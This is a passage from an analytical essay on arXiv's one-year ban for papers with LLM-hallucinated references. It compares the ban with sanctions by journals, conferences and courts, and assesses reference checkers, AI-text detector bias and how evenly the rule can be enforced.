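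Ambrogioni is right that some of these slips are harmless, but they all carry the same one-year ban. arXiv already varies the peer-review-first requirement depending on the reason for the suspension, and it could vary the length of the ban that way too.

### Speeding tickets and second chances

Miller would treat a hallucinated reference like a minor speeding offence. Miller told Grove that "it shouldn't mean the death penalty" and that relying on a chatbot for references doesn't make someone a failed or deceptive scholar.

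The comparison with speeding supports Miller in a way he didn't mention, because in many countries drivers temporarily lose their licence after collecting enough tickets, while arXiv bans people for a first offence. But driving 3 mph over the limit is hardly different from obeying it, whereas a cited work either exists or doesn't. The death penalty is also a poor comparison for a year without arXiv, although Miller was speaking in June, before Sigurðsson had explained that the requirement for prior peer review usually ends.

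Some critics called for two strikes, so that a first offence would bring only a warning. With the numbers above, the careful researcher has a 39% chance of at least one faulty paper in a career, but a 9% chance of two or more. If a careless author's papers each have a 30% chance of a fault, the chance of a ban over ten papers is 97% under a one-strike rule and 85% under a two-strike rule. A second chance would therefore spare most of the careful authors whom a one-strike rule would ban, but few of the careless ones. The drawback is that anyone could submit one faulty paper without being banned, and moderators would have to deal with at least two from an author before arXiv could impose a ban.

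That consequence matters to arXiv, whose main aim, by Sigurðsson's account, was to stop repeated bad submissions. He wrote that outsiders don't see what arXiv rejects, some of which is "really really egregious". This is a good reason to be severe with people who keep sending junk, but a weaker reason to give the same penalty to someone who makes one mistake after 20 years of posting sound papers.

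In October Dietterich, too, blamed a minority, saying that a relatively small proportion of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate share of moderators' time (Gault, 2026, in 404 Media). arXiv responded with the limit of two papers a month. This slows such authors down without anyone having to decide who is at fault, but according to 澎湃新闻, Sigurðsson admitted that it also delays good papers.

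Others think a year is about right, or too short. Vainker told Grove that a year should be "an absolute minimum", because a made-up reference shows that the author is citing work without reading it. In his view, retraction was enough of a threat when everyone in a field knew each other and reputations mattered, but he isn't sure that many authors now fear getting caught. Anna Abalkina, a research integrity campaigner at the Free University of Berlin, told Times Higher Education that research has many rules and few ways of enforcing them. She welcomed the ban, which she sees as aimed mainly at paper mills.

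However, a one-year ban may matter little to a paper mill's customers, since someone who buys a place on one paper to win a promotion may never want to post on arXiv again. It does much more harm to a postdoctoral researcher who posts every few months. So even if arXiv is aiming at paper mills, the penalty is heaviest for the people who use arXiv as intended.

### No ban for a bad argument

Kovanovic objects that arXiv's penalties are inconsistent. In the article that ScienceAlert republished, he notes that arXiv has no equivalent ban for people who push discredited theories, rely on poor evidence or argue illogically. Any of these could mislead readers more than a single false reference in a background paragraph would.

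arXiv isn't quite as lenient about other faults as this suggests. Its moderators can decline a paper that falls below scholarly standards, and they look more closely at later papers from the same submitter. arXiv can also require some authors to publish in conventional journals first, which is much like the second part of the penalty. Dietterich told *Nature* that arXiv had already been penalising various breaches of its Code of Conduct, but until recently had no standard sanctions for misusing AI. What the author of an illogical paper escapes is a fixed term of exclusion announced in advance.

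That difference makes sense because authors need protection for unorthodox ideas but not for citing works that don't exist. To ban people for bad arguments, moderators would have to decide which arguments were bad, and they would sometimes be wrong. Authors with unorthodox ideas would have to worry about losing access for a year because a moderator disagreed with them.

The objection is harder to answer when the fault is the same and only its cause differs. Dietterich's rule covers only LLM output, yet a person who invents a reference without AI does so deliberately, which is worse than failing to check a chatbot. Dan Goldstein proposed banning those people too, which would make the rule more consistent. The rule would also be easier to apply if arXiv ignored where a false reference came from, but then it might ban someone who had merely copied one from another paper's bibliography.

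### Publishing somewhere else

Khalil doubts that the ban will achieve much, since banned researchers can carry on elsewhere. Dietterich answered that this was no reason for arXiv to host irresponsible work, and he told *Nature* that platforms need to work together to remove false references. In October Khalil made a similar point about rejected papers. According to 澎湃新闻, she expects them to move to other platforms, which would then have to deal with them. She wants preprint servers to do more checking, with tools that verify references and test whether a paper's code reproduces its results. Dietterich said that arXiv was testing some LLM-based screening but was far from being able to use it.

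Khalil and Dietterich judge the ban by different aims. Khalil is right that moving made-up references to another website does little to keep them out of the scientific literature. Dietterich's reply is convincing if the aim is to protect arXiv's readers and moderators, which the ban can do even if every banned author goes elsewhere. To protect the wider literature, he needs the cooperation he asked for from other platforms. That would make the penalty much harsher, because an author whom several platforms excluded together would have few places left to post.

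Khalil's objection also weakens the complaint that the ban is too severe, because the easier it is to find readers elsewhere, the less harm a year without arXiv does. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a machine learning researcher, has used GitHub, a website where programmers share code, instead of arXiv. That can work well for someone whose colleagues already follow their work. A doctoral student who posts a paper on GitHub may get hardly any readers, so the same ban hurts the student more.

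### What journals and conferences do

Journals and conferences mostly penalise the paper. The British Educational Research Association (BERA) removed 19 papers in May 2026 over suspected AI-generated references, according to Grove, and Vainker has urged it to retract more. BERA told Grove that when its journals' screening software flags a submission, editors may reject the paper or ask the author for corrections, depending on how severe the errors are and where they appear.

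Tay mentions two works that Springer Nature retracted, a machine learning book in which the publisher could not verify 25 of the 46 references and an article in which 12 of the 14 references did not exist. The dental journal that had cited a garbled version of Cabanac's preprint issued only a correction. These responses are closer to Miller's idea of a penalty that grows with the offence than to arXiv's fixed one-year penalty.

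Conferences can be stricter. During final checks for its 2026 meeting, ACL found that more than 100 accepted papers cited nonexistent works. Software flagged the references, and human experts confirmed that they were fake. The organisers then rejected all of the papers, whether a person or an LLM had made up the reference, while acknowledging that some authors might already have booked travel. Authors who want to try again must resubmit through the normal process.

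Losing an accepted ACL paper may well hurt a young researcher more than a year without arXiv. But ACL didn't penalise the authors' other papers, and the authors can correct the reference and resubmit. arXiv couldn't rely on rejecting the paper, because an author could fix the reference and upload it again within days. It therefore has more reason than a conference to penalise authors as well as reject papers, though it could first try refusing the faulty paper for some months.

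The two big machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR, both treat hallucinated citations as grounds for rejection or retraction, according to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*. In its guidelines for papers on evaluations and datasets, NeurIPS (2026) makes authors fully responsible for their references and tells them to verify citations. Under its main handbook, NeurIPS (2026) can respond to breaches of its code of ethics by revoking a paper's publication, informing the authors' institutions, sharing their names with sister conferences and imposing sanctions at future meetings. ICLR may also reject a reviewer's own submission if the reviewer posts a very poor review with hallucinated references.

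NeurIPS can go further than arXiv in some cases, but it doesn't set a fixed penalty. This lets it be lenient, but makes it harder for authors to know what to expect.

### What courts do to lawyers

Grove also mentions two American lawyers whom the Ninth Circuit appeals court suspended for six months after they repeatedly filed briefs with hallucinated references. In the suspension order, *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026), the judges gave a different main reason.

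Mike Singh Sethi signed a brief for people seeking asylum that cited two cases that never existed. He later asked to replace them with real cases with similar names, and called the originals typographical errors. His colleague William Rounds, whose name was not on the brief, told the judges three times that nobody had used AI, then conceded minutes later that somebody might have. The judges said they disciplined the two lawyers so severely because of this repeated lack of candour, and that lesser sanctions might have been enough if they had disclosed the use of AI and apologised when they first asked to correct the brief. The court also fined each of them $2,500, according to the ABA Journal's *Attorneys' lack of candor over AI errors leads to stricter sanctions*.

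Other courts have chosen different penalties. Georgia's supreme court suspended a prosecutor, Deborah Leslie, from practising before it for six months after she repeatedly filed documents in a murder case with AI-generated citations to wrong or fictitious cases, according to the ABA Journal's *Prosecutor suspended by state supreme court for artificial intelligence use*. The Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, fined two lawyers $15,000 each and made them pay the other side's legal fees for the appeal, LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) reports. Their briefs had more than two dozen fake or misrepresented citations, but the court did not expressly find that AI had produced them. The Ninth Circuit judges likewise wrote that it generally doesn't matter whether a fake case comes from AI or from a lawyer's "own natural intelligence",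 which is Goldstein's position.

arXiv's year isn't twice as harsh as a six-month suspension just because it is twice as long. A suspended lawyer may lose income and have to hand over clients, and a false precedent can affect whether somebody gets asylum. The courts' standard of care is also higher. The Ninth Circuit expects lawyers to read every authority they cite, and arXiv bans nobody for failing to do that.

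The Ninth Circuit takes account of what people do once they learn of an error, and arXiv could do the same. An author who finds a made-up reference in a paper already on arXiv can upload a corrected version, but the old one stays public as evidence. In his thread, Dietterich offered no lighter penalty to authors who report their own mistakes, and Sigurðsson didn't mention one in July. An honest author therefore has a reason to say nothing about such a reference.

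## Whether the rule can be enforced evenly

Yin and colleagues estimate that arXiv's moderators miss nearly four in five hallucinated references, so the ban will reach only some of the people it was meant for. Several critics expect authors with connections and fluent English to escape it more often, which would be harder to accept than random enforcement. The way arXiv looks for cases gives these critics some reason to worry.

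### How arXiv finds a case

arXiv uses software to pick out submissions that need a closer look. Dietterich, replying to a critic on X, called it "a standard LLM detection algorithm", meaning a program that estimates whether an LLM wrote a text. Moderators then examine the papers it selects. If a faulty paper gets through, readers can file a Code of Conduct complaint, as Sigurðsson told CERN Courier. In either case the section chair has to confirm the evidence, and the author may appeal.

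Moderators have little time to check references. According to Singh, they used to skim ten to fifteen abstracts a day, but they now learn much less from a quick look because an empty paper can be as well written as a good one. A moderator who reads only the abstract doesn't see the reference list, so the software has a lot of influence over whose references anyone checks.

Readers' complaints are uneven in a different way. They should work against well-known researchers, who have more readers who might report them. But a complaint only helps if arXiv acts on it. Tuğrulcan Elmas told Dietterich that he had reported an AI paper with hallucinated references a few months earlier, and was sarcastic about the response he got. Dietterich asked whether he had filed a Code of Conduct complaint. If arXiv takes only that kind of complaint seriously, readers who don't know about it will report papers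 to no effect.

### Detecting AI prose and looking up references

General detectors of AI-written text can't tell whether a reference exists because, as *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) points out, they don't look references up. To check whether references exist, arXiv needs a reference checker, which searches databases for each cited work.

An author can also dispute an accusation of inventing a reference more easily than one of writing like a chatbot, because producing the cited paper settles the matter. An author accused of writing like a chatbot has no comparable proof, and nobody can check an AI-text detector's evidence. A plagiarism checker can show the copied passage, but a detector gives only a verdict and a probability score, as *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) explains.

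Even a correct result from a text detector would be only a clue to an offence, not proof, because arXiv lets authors write with LLMs. Yin and colleagues estimated LLM use from the wording of abstracts and found that arXiv subfields with more of it had more hallucinated references. Individual papers showed the same tendency. The correlation across subfields was 0.44, which leaves about four-fifths of the variation between them unexplained. So a text detector will flag many papers with sound references and miss a paper whose author wrote every sentence but had a chatbot compile the bibliography.

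### How a reference checker works

Most reference checkers extract the reference list, parse each entry into fields such as authors, title, year, journal and DOI, and search databases such as Crossref, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex for a matching work. They compare the record they find with the citation and flag any entry that has no match or a poor one. The checker in *RefVerifier* (2026) labels each entry validated, suspicious or "unvalidatable", which covers things like unpublished manuscripts that no database would list. The free tool that *CheckIfExist* (2026) describes returns results within seconds.

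Every step of checking a reference can go wrong. Software often garbles references when it extracts them from a PDF. arXiv has an advantage because many authors upload their papers in LaTeX, a typesetting language that keeps the bibliography as structured text. Yin and colleagues could read the bibliography files directly for 60.9% of the arXiv papers they studied. The search can fail if the databases don't cover a small regional journal or an old technical report, and the comparison can fail if a work's title changed between the preprint and the published version.

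Checkers also miss some bad references. A checker that compares only titles will accept a real title with invented authors. *Testing Our Foundations* describes one such reference, which had a real paper's title and venue, but every author was wrong. A checker may also accept an invented work if a database contains an entry for it taken from somebody else's reference list.

Some of these failures would affect certain fields more than others. Yin and colleagues say that their method can fail to match real references in heavily mathematical papers and has limited coverage of fields whose citations leave out titles. Physicists often cite only the authors, journal, volume and page. With a checker that relied on titles, arXiv would raise more false alarms about mathematicians and catch fewer physicists, even if everyone were equally careful.

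### Seven false alarms

Tay, the Singapore librarian, tested one checker, Scholar Sidekick, on 50 references from each of two AI search tools, Consensus and Undermind. The checker matched 93 of the 100 with confidence, though 14 of those had small errors such as a wrong year. It flagged the other seven as suspicious, but Tay looked them up himself and found they were all real.

The most common reason for a false flag was that a study existed in several versions with different titles. Some references had no DOI, so the checker could identify them only by title. Others listed the wrong first author or left a word out of the title, as when "Cite Unseen" became "Unseen".

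Suppose a checker has a 7% chance of wrongly flagging each sound reference, independently of the others. A paper with 40 sound references then has a just over 94% chance (1 − 0.93⁴⁰) of at least one false flag. If arXiv banned authors whenever the checker flagged a reference, it would ban nearly everyone who cites 40 works.

Tay called his test small and informal, and his sample isn't typical of what researchers cite. Every reference came from a search tool that had found the work in a database, so the list was unlikely to include the obscure items that checkers have most trouble with. The references also came as structured data, so the checker didn't have to read a PDF. Both probably made the false-flag rate lower than it would be for ordinary papers. The flags also aren't independent, since an author who leaves out DOIs will do so throughout the list, which would put more false flags in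 some papers and none in others.

Badalova and Mayr got much worse results. They ran five checkers on 104 references from three documents, after checking by hand that 71 were sound and 33 had problems. HalluCiteChecker raised the fewest false alarms, but it still flagged 20 of the sound references and missed 15 of the faulty ones. RefChecker missed only one faulty reference but flagged 36 sound ones, and HalRef flagged 53 sound ones. With error rates like these, relying on any of the five tools could lead to accusations against many careful authors. However, the researchers counted wrong DOIs and mismatched authors as problems, so some of the 33 faulty references were to real works, and three documents are too few to establish a reliable error rate for any tool.

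False alarms are an even bigger problem when real cases are rare. The arXiv papers that Yin and colleagues studied had about 30 references each, and by August 2025 about 0.39% of references were hallucinated. 澎湃新闻 reports that arXiv's moderators now handle about 1,000 papers a day. Those papers would have about 30,000 references, about 117 of them hallucinated. A checker that caught 90% of the hallucinated references and falsely flagged 7% of the real ones would flag about 2,200 references a day, of which only about 105, or one in 21, would be hallucinated. For comparison, Xu and colleagues' 16 research assistants took about a month to look into 2,530 references.

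*Testing Our Foundations* found a similar proportion in practice. The researchers checked 464 candidates by hand and confirmed only 30 as hallucinated, about one in 15. They were deliberately conservative, so some of the others may have been hallucinated too. A moderator has to be just as conservative for the evidence to be incontrovertible.

### Who gets picked for scrutiny

Justin Angel, replying to Dietterich on X, guessed that arXiv would apply the policy selectively, depending on "institutional privilege and personal notoriety", and end up silencing people without connections. He added that he hoped to be wrong. Dietterich agreed that arXiv's process could be biased, mentioned the detection software and the moderators as possible sources, and said arXiv would love to work with researchers who wanted to study the problem.

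Minas Karamanis made the objection at greater length in a comment on 4gravitons. He thought the policy itself was fine, but wrote that AI-text detectors often flag people who write English as a second language or in a formal style, and that these people are often the least able to contest a decision. He imagined a well-known professor who submits something sloppy and gets an email and a second chance, while a postdoc at a less-connected institution gets a year's ban. Another reader ran his comment through the detector Pangram, which rated it 100% AI-generated. The reader said this would be funny if the rating was right, but would illustrate Karamanis's point if it was wrong.

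The best-known evidence for this bias is from 2023, when Liang and colleagues tried seven detectors on essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average the detectors classified more than half of these essays as AI-generated, but they made almost no mistakes with essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports that the detectors flagged the TOEFL essays much less often after the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary. They flagged the American essays more often after ChatGPT simplified the wording. A non-native speaker could therefore avoid suspicion by using AI.

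The usual explanation is that many detectors measure how predictable a text is, because LLMs tend to choose likely words, and people with a limited vocabulary do too. This doesn't hold for every language. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) found that essays by non-native speakers of Czech were on average less predictable than those by native speakers. But most arXiv authors write in English, so this finding is of little help to them.

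The evidence is also weaker for research papers than for short essays. Turnitin, which sells detection software, reported that its tool treated native and non-native writers significantly differently only in texts under 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated*. Full papers are far longer than that, but abstracts usually aren't, and Dietterich did not say which part of a paper arXiv's software checks. Detectors can also be wrong about longer texts. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), a review of the field, cites a study of medical papers in which detectors misclassified around 8% of human-written manuscripts from some types of journal. The review concludes that detectors aren't reliable enough for decisions with serious consequences. *Style as a Confound* (2026) set out to test 13 detectors on academic writing by non-native speakers,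 which is much closer to what arXiv receives than exam essays are.

The 4gravitons blogger replied to Karamanis that arXiv would act on obvious blunders, such as a chatbot's remark left in the text, rather than police style. Nobody makes such blunders just by writing formal English, he said. He agreed that arXiv would probably enforce the rule unevenly, as it had with earlier grounds for bans.

This is a good answer to the fear that arXiv will ban innocent people for their prose, but not to the fear that it will ban some guilty people and overlook others. Suppose native and non-native speakers each submit 1,000 papers, and 40 in each group contain a hallucinated reference. Suppose also that the detection software sends moderators 10% of the native speakers' papers and 30% of the non-native speakers', whether or not the references are real, and that the moderators make no mistakes. Four papers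 by native speakers and 12 by non-native speakers would lead to bans. All 16 decisions would be correct, but non-native speakers would be three times as likely to be banned for the same fault.

These numbers are made up, and the gap on arXiv could be much smaller, or even reverse if non-native speakers polish their drafts with an LLM the software doesn't recognise. arXiv could find out by having someone check the references in a random sample of papers and comparing the authors at fault with the authors it has banned. It could also hide the authors' names from whoever decides whether a reference exists, since that question doesn't depend on who wrote the paper.

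### Too many papers to punish

Reese Richardson, a research-integrity specialist at Northwestern, doubts that arXiv can punish more than a fraction of offenders. He told Times Higher Education that, based on Yin and colleagues' estimates, thousands of manuscripts with hallucinated references would be posted to arXiv every year. Staff would have to judge each case and handle appeals, and he expected this work to be onerous even if arXiv pursued only a few cases. Such limited enforcement would give other authors little reason to start checking their references.

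He may have understated the problem. Yin and colleagues' figures suggest that roughly one arXiv paper in 28 had a hallucinated reference by the summer of 2025. arXiv was receiving about 40,000 submissions a month in September 2026, so the same share would be more than 1,400 papers a month. If each had three authors, arXiv would have to ban over 4,000 people a month, or fewer if some were repeat offenders. Even if the true number is a tenth of that, nearly 300 volunteers with other work to do could not handle it.

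Anna Abalkina, the research-integrity campaigner in Berlin, defended the rule to Times Higher Education partly on the ground that authors can appeal. She also thinks it is aimed at paper mills. Her research has found that more people are posting preprints to collect citations, and that paper mills had offered many conference papers for sale before anyone submitted them. If paper mills and similar businesses cause most of the trouble, arXiv doesn't need to catch everyone. Brian Nosek, who directs the Center for Open Science, similarly told Nature that he had informal evidence that a small number of people were producing a substantial share of AI slop.

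Slop and hallucinated references are different problems. A few people could be writing most of the worthless papers, but Yin and colleagues found that hallucinated references are spread thinly across many authors' work. A rule that uses hallucinated references to find paper mills will therefore catch many people who have never dealt with a paper mill.

Appeals are more useful against false accusations than Karamanis's comment suggests. A postdoc can send arXiv a link showing that a cited article exists as easily as a professor can. But an appeal doesn't help someone who did cite a nonexistent work and objects that others did the same and kept their accounts, because uneven enforcement is not a defence.

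### How much a small risk deters

Dietterich told *Nature* that arXiv was publicising its penalties to deter careless use of AI. Deterrence depends heavily on the chance of getting caught. Suppose, hypothetically, that an author who posts a paper with a hallucinated reference has a 5% chance of a 12-month ban. The expected penalty is then 0.6 months without arXiv, or about 18 days.

Most careless authors don't know whether their list contains a hallucinated reference. If the chance is one in 28, the expected loss from not checking falls to about 16 hours of arXiv access. Checking 60 references takes about two hours of work. A researcher who posts twice a year would hardly notice 16 hours without access and might sensibly skip the check on selfish grounds, though one racing a rival might decide differently. The calculation leaves out embarrassment and the peer-review-first requirement, either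 of which could matter more than the ban.

arXiv could double the expected cost by banning people for two years or by catching twice as many. On paper these come to the same thing, but a longer ban would make the rule more like a lottery, in which 19 offenders out of 20 lose nothing and one loses two years. Catching more people spreads the cost more evenly and would let arXiv shorten the ban without weakening the deterrent. It also takes far more of moderators' time, which is what arXiv is short of.

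The calculation looks better for arXiv if its main aim is to stop people from repeatedly submitting bad papers, which was Sigurðsson's explanation in the message that Economist Writing Every Day reproduced. With a 5% chance of detection each time, someone who submits one faulty paper will probably escape, but someone who submits 20 has a 64% chance of being caught at least once, even if nobody singles out repeat offenders. Richardson's objection is much stronger if the aim is to make ordinary authors check their references.

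### Warning authors instead

Several people would prefer arXiv to catch hallucinated references before it posts a paper. In the article that ScienceAlert republished, Kovanovic suggested that, instead of the ban, AI could check reference lists and a person could look at whatever it flags. The 4gravitons blogger, who supports the ban, wondered why hallucinated references are possible on arXiv, since nearly all its users can program a little and particle physicists already copy their citations from a database called INSPIRE. He would like arXiv to link each citation to a real paper at submission and show an error message if the link fails, with exceptions for a few items such as personal communications.

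One of his readers, Sylvain Ribault, pointed out that Wikipedia already has a similar system, called Cite Q, and that most editors don't use it. Typing a reference is easier than creating a database entry for a work that doesn't have one. arXiv could make its system compulsory, which Wikipedia hasn't done, but authors who cite old books or foreign journals would then spend more time on exceptions than everyone else.

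Warning authors when they upload a paper would be less trouble than having moderators investigate every flag. arXiv could run a checker on each upload, show the author any flagged references, and ask for a correction or a link to the work. At Tay's false-flag rate, a paper with 40 sound references would get about three false flags. The author should know these works and could deal with the flags in a few minutes. Without the warning, moderators would have to investigate more than 2,000 flags a day about works they don't know. The warning would also apply to all authors, whatever their prose style or university, so it would avoid the main problem with using a text detector to choose papers.

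Warning authors about specific references would also make the ban easier to justify. An author who ignored a warning about reference 17 could hardly claim to have overlooked the problem, and arXiv could ban only those who ignored a warning. Co-authors could get the same warning by email.

But a warning would deprive arXiv of evidence. By Dietterich's reasoning, a hallucinated reference is useful because it reveals authors who didn't check their work. If the software flags the reference, a careless author can delete it and post a paper that is otherwise no more reliable. A paper mill could do the same for every customer. Kovanovic and Dietterich therefore have different aims. A warning is clearly better for keeping false citations out of the literature, but worse for identifying authors who don't read what they submit.

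arXiv may not be able to do it soon in any case. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that there is no shortage of possible tools. The difficulty is the work of testing them and building them into a production system, when each has a short useful life because AI tools change and users adapt to whatever arXiv does. Badalova and Mayr's results support his caution. RefChecker can already pass suspicious references to an LLM that searches the web, and it still flagged half of the sound ones, although they note that results depend on setting up such components correctly. An AI agent that opened each publisher's page and read it should do better than a program that mostly compares database records. arXiv would still have to test it on the regional journals and old reports that cause most of the trouble.

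### Whether easy checking excuses authors

Software can now check references, and people draw opposite conclusions from this. David Sanders, the Purdue biologist whom Grove interviewed, thinks that failing to check is even harder to excuse when checking is so easy. Kovanovic would say that if it is so easy, arXiv should do it and stop banning people for errors a computer could have fixed.

Sanders has the better argument about blame. The less effort a precaution takes, the worse it is to skip it, and it's not much of an excuse that somebody else could also have taken it. A driver who reverses without looking is careless even if the car park could have installed a mirror. But Kovanovic's point bears on the size of the penalty. If arXiv can easily prevent the harm and chooses not to, it has less reason to say that only a year's ban will protect its readers.

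Authors can also take Sanders's advice and still get caught. HalluCiteChecker missed nearly half of the faulty references in Badalova and Mayr's test, so an author could run it, see no warning and post a paper with a hallucinated reference. That author did check the LLM's output, although not well enough. Dietterich's rule is for authors who did not check, so a saved report from a reputable checker would be a good reason for leniency on appeal. It would be a poor reason if the author had ignored half the flags on the assumption that they were false alarms, as many people would after a few dozen of them.

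### Miller's forecast

James Miller told Grove in June that he expected hallucinated references to disappear within a few years or even months. If he is right, arXiv will soon have nothing to punish under its rule.

The technology could prove him right. Tay explains that some AI search tools prevent invented references by retrieving real papers, labeling each one, and requiring the LLM to cite those labels. Ordinary code then checks that every label in the answer matches a retrieved paper, and sends the answer back to the LLM if one doesn't. As long as the database is sound, the LLM can't invent a paper. If every chatbot and writing program worked like this, the most common source of hallucinated references would disappear.

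So far, hallucinated references have become more common. Yin and colleagues saw no sign of the rise levelling off on arXiv up to August 2025, even though LLMs had become much better at reasoning and many could search the web. *Testing Our Foundations* confirmed three hallucinated references in the 2025 proceedings of SIGCSE TS, a large computing education conference, and 17 in the 2026 proceedings. Both studies examined papers written before this year's models came out, so they can't refute Miller. But they show that for some time after better tools appear, many authors can go on using the old ones or use the new ones badly.

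If Miller is right, the few hallucinated references that remain will be stronger evidence of carelessness than they are now, because anyone who submits one must have avoided tools that nearly everybody else uses. arXiv would also have far fewer cases to judge, so it could enforce the rule more evenly. But the decline would not help with real papers cited for claims they don't contain.

### What the figures since May can show

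arXiv does not appear to have published how many authors it has banned, how many have appealed or how many appeals succeeded. 澎湃新闻, relaying a report by *Nature*, wrote in October that arXiv had banned a group of authors over hallucinated references in May. It gave no number, and the sentence may just be a loose description of Dietterich's announcement. Without figures broken down by field, country and career stage, nobody outside arXiv can tell whether Angel's prediction has come true.

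The figures arXiv does publish cover submissions. It received about 30,000 a month from March to July 2026 and 40,363 in September. The cap that took effect on 1 October limits each submitter to two new papers a month and three active submissions at any time (Gault, 2026). Previously, moderators decided for themselves when somebody was submitting too much. arXiv called the cap a stopgap while it improves its own tools and works out what to expect of authors who use advanced AI tools.

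A fixed cap on submissions is much easier to apply evenly than a judgment about carelessness. A third paper in October has to wait whether it comes from a famous professor or a student. SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, already allowed only one paper a week. Its director, Philip Cohen, said that people sometimes have good reasons to upload three papers at once, but that several in quick succession are usually a sign of AI slop. Siddhesh Zādéy of Columbia University thought the cap would not hold back research, since two preprints a month is already a lot of work. People who want arXiv to judge papers on their merits dislike that a cap treats careful and careless authors alike.

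Submissions rose despite the cap, to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is about 4% more than in September. Without the cap, the increase might have been larger. But the cap doesn't stop new people from submitting, or co-authors from taking turns, as telescoper predicted large collaborations would.

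October's record number of submissions is even weaker evidence about the ban. arXiv meant the ban to reduce the number of papers that nobody had checked, not the total. If every author in October had verified every reference, the total could still have been 42,152. It also includes papers that moderators later rejected, so it could rise while the quality of posted papers improved.

A better test would repeat Yin and colleagues' audit for the months before and after May 2026 to see whether the share of hallucinated references on arXiv fell. Better AI models could also lower that share, so the test should compare arXiv with bioRxiv and SSRN, the other preprint servers in the audit. Better models should reduce hallucinated references on all three, while arXiv's ban should mainly affect arXiv. The ban could have some effect on the other servers, though, because some researchers post on more than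 one and would presumably check their references for all of them.
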